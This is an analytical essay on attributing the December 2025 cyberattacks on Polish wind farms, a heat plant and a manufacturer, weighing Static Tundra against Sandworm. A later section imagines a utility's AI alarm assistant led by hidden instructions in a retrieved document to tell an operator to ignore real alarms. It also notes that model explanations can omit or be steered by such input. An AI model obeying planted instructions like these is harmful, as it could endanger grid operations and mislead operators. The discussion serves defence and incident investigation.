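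When security companies name a "group", they usually mean a cluster of intrusions that seem related because they share servers, tools or methods. Each company draws the boundaries from its own data. NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), an advisory issued with agencies from about a dozen allied countries, lists six industry names, including Static Tundra and Berserk Bear, related to the activity of Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). It warns that these names may not match the agencies' own groupings one to one.

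### Why a plausible culprit is not evidence

Suppose the fictional utility wrote a scenario last spring in which a foreign intelligence service falsifies the load readings for substation B, and in July the substation fails just as the scenario describes. The utility had also written an accidental and an operational branch that end in the same outage. All three fit equally well, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the probability of an attack doesn't change, even if staff feel that the scenario has come true.

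Motive is also weak evidence of who was responsible. A hostile service that wanted to cut off the utility's customers in July probably wanted to in May and June as well, when nothing happened. The analyst should count that hostility once, by setting a higher base rate for attacks. Counting it again after the outage would make the service look guilty of any failure, whatever the cause. Several other groups may share the motive.

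Investigators can still use a scenario to decide where to look. If it predicts that the service would enter through a supplier's account, they can check that account's logs. An unexplained login would be evidence whether or not anyone had predicted it.

### The attacks of 29 December 2025

The attackers in Poland struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company on the same day, during cold weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

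Every farm had an internet-facing device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Users could log in to it without a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. From there the attackers reached the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator, and logged in with default passwords. On one make of controller they installed altered firmware with 240 invalid bytes at the program's starting point, which made the device restart endlessly. On another they ran a command to delete every file.

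The farms kept generating electricity, but grid operators lost contact with them. CERT Polska found that the attackers could have disrupted generation, although losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid.

At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to spread a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the office network. Security software detected the wiper when it began changing decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines.

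Nobody disputes that the attacks were deliberate, and the evidence that one actor was behind them is strong. The wiper used at one of the farms was the same program as the first one used at the heat plant, except for a removed file path. The same server address appeared in logins at several organisations. CERT Polska later found that the intruder at the second Polish plant had disabled network equipment in the same way as at the farms. However, it could not fully confirm that whoever explored the heat plant's network between March and July was the same actor who was active there late in the year.

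### Static Tundra or Sandworm

Analysts try to identify the group behind an attack by comparing it with earlier ones. They compare the infrastructure (the servers and routers the attackers worked through), the code, and the attackers' behaviour, such as their choice of targets and the order of their steps. Governments may also have intelligence they can't publish, such as intercepted messages or reports from informants.

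ESET, the Slovak security company whose product had blocked the wiper, attributed it to Sandworm, a group commonly linked to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Sandworm caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. ESET's researchers compared the Polish wiper, which they named DynoWiper, with ZOV, a wiper Sandworm had used against a Ukrainian financial institution a month earlier. Both wipers skip certain folders and treat small and large files differently. Both times, the attackers spread the wiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature that lets administrators send instructions to every computer in an organisation. The deployment scripts worked similarly but shared little code.

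ESET added that Sandworm often attacks energy companies, and that it knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers against targets in the European Union. As a reason for doubt, it noted that Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, by spying quietly or disguising destruction as ransomware. ESET attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with "medium" confidence, compared with "high" for ZOV.

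The industrial security company Dragos came to a similar view. Its *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with "moderate confidence" to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. Dragos had helped respond to one of the incidents, so it may have seen evidence that others had not. But its *ELECTRUM* brief leaves out all details from that work, so outsiders can't check how much they support the conclusion. The two companies' agreement is also weaker than it looks, because both compared the attack with the same group's history.

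CERT Polska started from the hijacked servers and Cisco routers that the attackers had worked through. In commercial records of internet traffic, the team found more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. After consulting threat-intelligence companies, it concluded that the traffic among these devices largely overlapped with what Cisco and the FBI had described for Static Tundra. The overlap covered the first break-in, the theft of data and the connections used to launch the wiper. Static Tundra was known for its interest in energy companies and its ability to attack industrial equipment, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

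The Polish team also examined the similarities to Sandworm's wipers and judged them too general to attribute DynoWiper to the same family. But it wrote that it could not conclusively determine whether Sandworm had taken part "to any extent".

The two positions are closer than the news coverage suggested. ESET attributes only the wiping to Sandworm. It says it could not see how the attackers first got in, and that another group may have provided that access. CERT Polska's best evidence concerns the route the attackers used. Both could be right if one group gained access and the other supplied the wiper, but CERT Polska also traced the launch of the wiper to the Static Tundra infrastructure, which makes such a clear split less likely.

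CERT Polska's attribution chapter names only a cluster. Reuters' *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* (2026) goes further in its headline. Attributing the attacks to the FSB is reasonable, since the FBI had already linked this kind of activity to the agency, but it is a separate claim that rests on the FBI's evidence.

ESET kept its medium-confidence attribution in its later activity report, which covers October 2025 to March 2026. On 13 July 2026, governments backed the competing attribution. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the UK government joined EU member states in attributing the attack on Poland's energy grid to Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement of the same day blamed the centre for sabotage in Poland, including at heat and power plants. The Polish government welcomed the EU statement in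 its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that President Putin had called European accusations baseless a month earlier.

Neither the British nor the EU statement gives technical evidence or a level of confidence. The governments may have intelligence that establishes who was responsible, or they may have relied largely on CERT Polska's work, in which case their agreement adds little. The British announcement is also imprecise on a point that outsiders can check. It warns that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heating customers.

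### Comparing the explanations

Analysts tend to collect evidence for the first suspect they think of. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, checks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and gives the most weight to evidence that is hard to reconcile with some of them.

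| Evidence | Static Tundra alone | Sandworm alone | Both groups | An imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure overlaps with Static Tundra's | Fits | Hard to explain | Fits | Possible, if it hijacked the same devices |
| Wiper resembles Sandworm's in design, with different code | Possible | Fits | Fits | Possible |
| No earlier destructive attack linked to Static Tundra | Somewhat surprising | Fits | Fits | Fits |
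| Sandworm usually hid its attacks in Poland | Fits | Somewhat surprising | Somewhat surprising | Fits |
| The targets were energy companies | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The first row is the most useful for choosing between the explanations. The last row fits all of them, so it can't help, although ESET counted it as evidence for Sandworm.

Bayes' rule can show what follows, using invented numbers and leaving the imitator aside. Suppose an analyst begins with probabilities of 25% for Static Tundra alone, 60% for Sandworm alone and 15% for both. The infrastructure overlap would appear in 80% of cases if Static Tundra took part and in 5% if it didn't. The general resemblance to Sandworm's wipers would appear in 60% of cases if Sandworm took part and in 30% if it didn't. Multiplying these and dividing by the total gives:

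| | Before | After both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Static Tundra alone | 25% | 40% |
| Sandworm alone | 60% | 12% |
| Both | 15% | 48% |

The probability that Static Tundra took part rises from 40% to 88%, while Sandworm's falls only from 75% to 60%. The most likely explanation in this example is that the two groups cooperated, which an analyst who insisted on choosing one group would miss. With a lower starting probability for cooperation, Static Tundra acting alone would be the most likely explanation, so the example doesn't establish who was responsible in the real case. The published evidence supports Static Tundra's involvement better than Sandworm's, and leaves open whether Sandworm took part at all.

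### False flags, shared tools and erased logs

Attackers can plant clues that point to someone else. ESET lists Olympic Destroyer, which struck the organisers of the 2018 Winter Olympics, among Sandworm's attacks. Its makers copied a piece of hidden header data from a North Korean group's malware, and some analysts at first blamed North Korea. A January 2024 version of the ZOV wiper was disguised as ransomware, displaying what looked like a ransom note with a Bitcoin address that didn't exist.

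An internet address can mislead investigators about who was responsible, even if nobody planned it. At the Polish heat plant, the attackers sent traffic through a server belonging to a children's programming school in Vladivostok. ESET thinks they had probably hijacked the server, which anyone in the world could have done, so its location doesn't show that the attackers were Russian.

The attackers used several programs that anyone can download, including Impacket and Rubeus, so finding one of these in two attacks does little to connect them. A rare mistake in the code is better evidence. DynoWiper's list of folders to skip has "program files(x86)" without the space that Windows puts before the bracket. If another wiper had the same mistake, the two would probably share an author or some code. ZOV's list has the space, so this mistake does not link it to DynoWiper.

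Groups also give one another access to their victims. In 2025 ESET confirmed that the group UAC-0099 had broken into Ukrainian organisations and handed the access to Sandworm. According to The Hacker News (2026), Dragos describes a lasting arrangement in which one group it tracks gains access and ELECTRUM carries out the attack. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) warns that such sharing complicates attribution. An investigator who identifies the group that broke in may therefore not have identified the group that carried out the attack.

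Analysts can interpret the same behaviour differently. Dragos judged the Polish operation opportunistic and rushed, whereas IOActive (2026), another security company, saw sophistication in its planning, coordination and timing. There is evidence for both. The altered firmware carried a version number that none of the affected farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the firmware elsewhere in advance. But they compiled two new copies of the wiper on the afternoon of the attack, after the first had failed. The compilation times come from the files themselves, and CERT Polska cautions that an attacker can easily forge them, although they match the course of events.

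The attackers reset every firewall at the farms to factory settings, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them. It therefore could not tell whether the attackers had first used a software flaw or a password that worked at several sites. The attribution depended heavily on records kept by outsiders.

### Code written by AI

None of the published accounts mentions an AI system at the Polish sites, but the attackers seem to have used one to write part of their code. At the manufacturing company, they ran a different wiper, a script that CERT Polska named LazyWiper. One of its functions overwrites 32 bytes of a file, skips 16 and repeats, which destroys about two-thirds of the contents. The function's layout and coding style differ from the rest of the script, and it contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The method also looks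 faster than overwriting the whole file but is much slower in practice.

CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the script. It found no distinctive features in the script and decided that it "cannot be used in attribution". Analysts often connect one program with another through the programmer's habits, such as favourite names and repeated mistakes. When a model writes the code, many of those habits come from the model, so they can also appear in code that its many other users produce.

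That removes only one kind of evidence. CERT Polska could still connect the attack on the manufacturer with the others, because the attackers had spread LazyWiper with the same Group Policy mechanism. The finding is also not evidence of the attackers' nationality or skill, since a state agency and a teenager can ask a model for the same function. It rests on style alone, and nobody has published the prompts.

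If attackers use AI more, analysts will probably have to rely more on infrastructure and behaviour. A known group's coding style could also become easier to fake, because attackers can ask a model to imitate it. But attackers who use a commercial AI service leave prompts, payment details and login times with the provider. Those records could be better evidence than any coding habit, if the provider keeps them and investigators can get them. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no such records with a provider.

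### What a utility's own AI logs can add

The logs of the fictional utility's AI system mainly help with the first two claims. If the utility's alarm assistant tells an operator to ignore a real alarm, the log may contain the documents the assistant had retrieved, and one of them may include hidden instructions to dismiss alarms from substation B. Someone wrote those instructions on purpose. If a neighbouring utility finds the same wording in its own documents, the two attacks probably share a source.

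To trace the document to a person, investigators need to know which account uploaded it, which computer was used and who was using that computer. The AI log records the account at most, and the account's password may have been stolen.

An assistant's explanation is much weaker evidence than its log. When asked why it gave some advice, a language model composes a new answer, and experiments have shown that such answers can omit what changed the model's output. If the operator asks whether hackers were responsible, the assistant may reply confidently without having seen any firewall records. Hidden instructions could also steer the explanation. Investigators should save what the assistant says, treat it as a lead, and check it against the retrieved documents and access logs. Even complete logs may reveal nothing if the attacker used a well-hidden backdoor.

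### When attribution is worth the effort

Police and prosecutors need to identify individuals. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russians over Sandworm attacks, some of which had taken place almost five years earlier. Governments also need a culprit before they can impose sanctions for an attack. Euronews (2026) reports that the July sanctions package covered nine people and four entities on the EU side and 24 names on the British side. However, the sanctions were only loosely linked to the attack. The British announcement lists GRU officers, people behind password-stealing software and staff of a propaganda outlet, but identifies none of them as a member of Centre 16.

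Who was responsible for an attack can affect a utility's insurance claim, because some policies exclude acts of war or state-backed attacks. A government's attribution may not settle the claim. Several governments blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that insurers could not use a war exclusion to deny a claim by the drug company Merck. A utility should find out before an incident what its policy excludes and whose attribution would count.

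Knowing the group can also improve defences. Centre 16 mostly looks for badly configured routers, so a utility that expects to be targeted by it should first check for default settings in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. A utility that expects Sandworm might watch for unexpected changes to Group Policy. Utilities have reason to stock spare controllers if the group destroys them, but backups may be enough if it only encrypts data.

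Most of the defensive work can start before the attacker is identified. Requiring a second login check and replacing the default passwords at the Polish farms would have obstructed the FSB, the GRU or a criminal gang in the same way. The software that halted the wiper at the heat plant did so without identifying who had sent it. NSA and its partners say of their own advice that many of Centre 16's methods overlap with those of other attackers, and that the same protections should work against them all.

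Attribution is also slow. The British and EU announcements came six and a half months after the attacks, and no utility can leave its controllers broken for that long. Once service is back, the utility can give its saved evidence to a national response team that can compare it with other cases. A single utility rarely sees enough attacks to do this itself.

### Wording that keeps the claims apart

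If an intruder did cause the outage at substation B, the fictional utility's report could use the confidence grades defined earlier and give each claim its own entry:

| Claim | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Deliberate act | "Known. Someone used a supplier's account to lower 38 stored load readings. The audit log records the edits, and the meter's memory holds the higher values." |
| Shared actor | "Probable. The same actor tried to enter the systems of two neighbouring utilities that week. All three used the same server and the same unusual account name." |
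| Known group | "Undetermined. One security company has linked the server to Group X. Other groups may use it, and we found no matching code." |
| State direction | "Not assessed. We hold no evidence about who gave the orders." |
| Use of AI tools | "Undetermined. One script resembles machine-written code. This does not help to identify its author." |

"Not assessed" means that nobody investigated who was responsible, while "undetermined" means that someone investigated and could not decide. If a government later names a state, the utility can add: "On 3 March the government attributed the attack to State Y. We have not seen its evidence." The utility should not change its own entry to "known" on that basis.

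Some common phrases blur these distinctions. "Consistent with Group X" is true of almost any attack on an energy company, so the writer should add which other groups the evidence fits. "Linked to" can mean anything from a shared server to a signed order, so the report should specify the link. "Sophisticated" often reflects the victim's surprise rather than the attacker's skill, and at the Polish farms many of the passwords were factory defaults.
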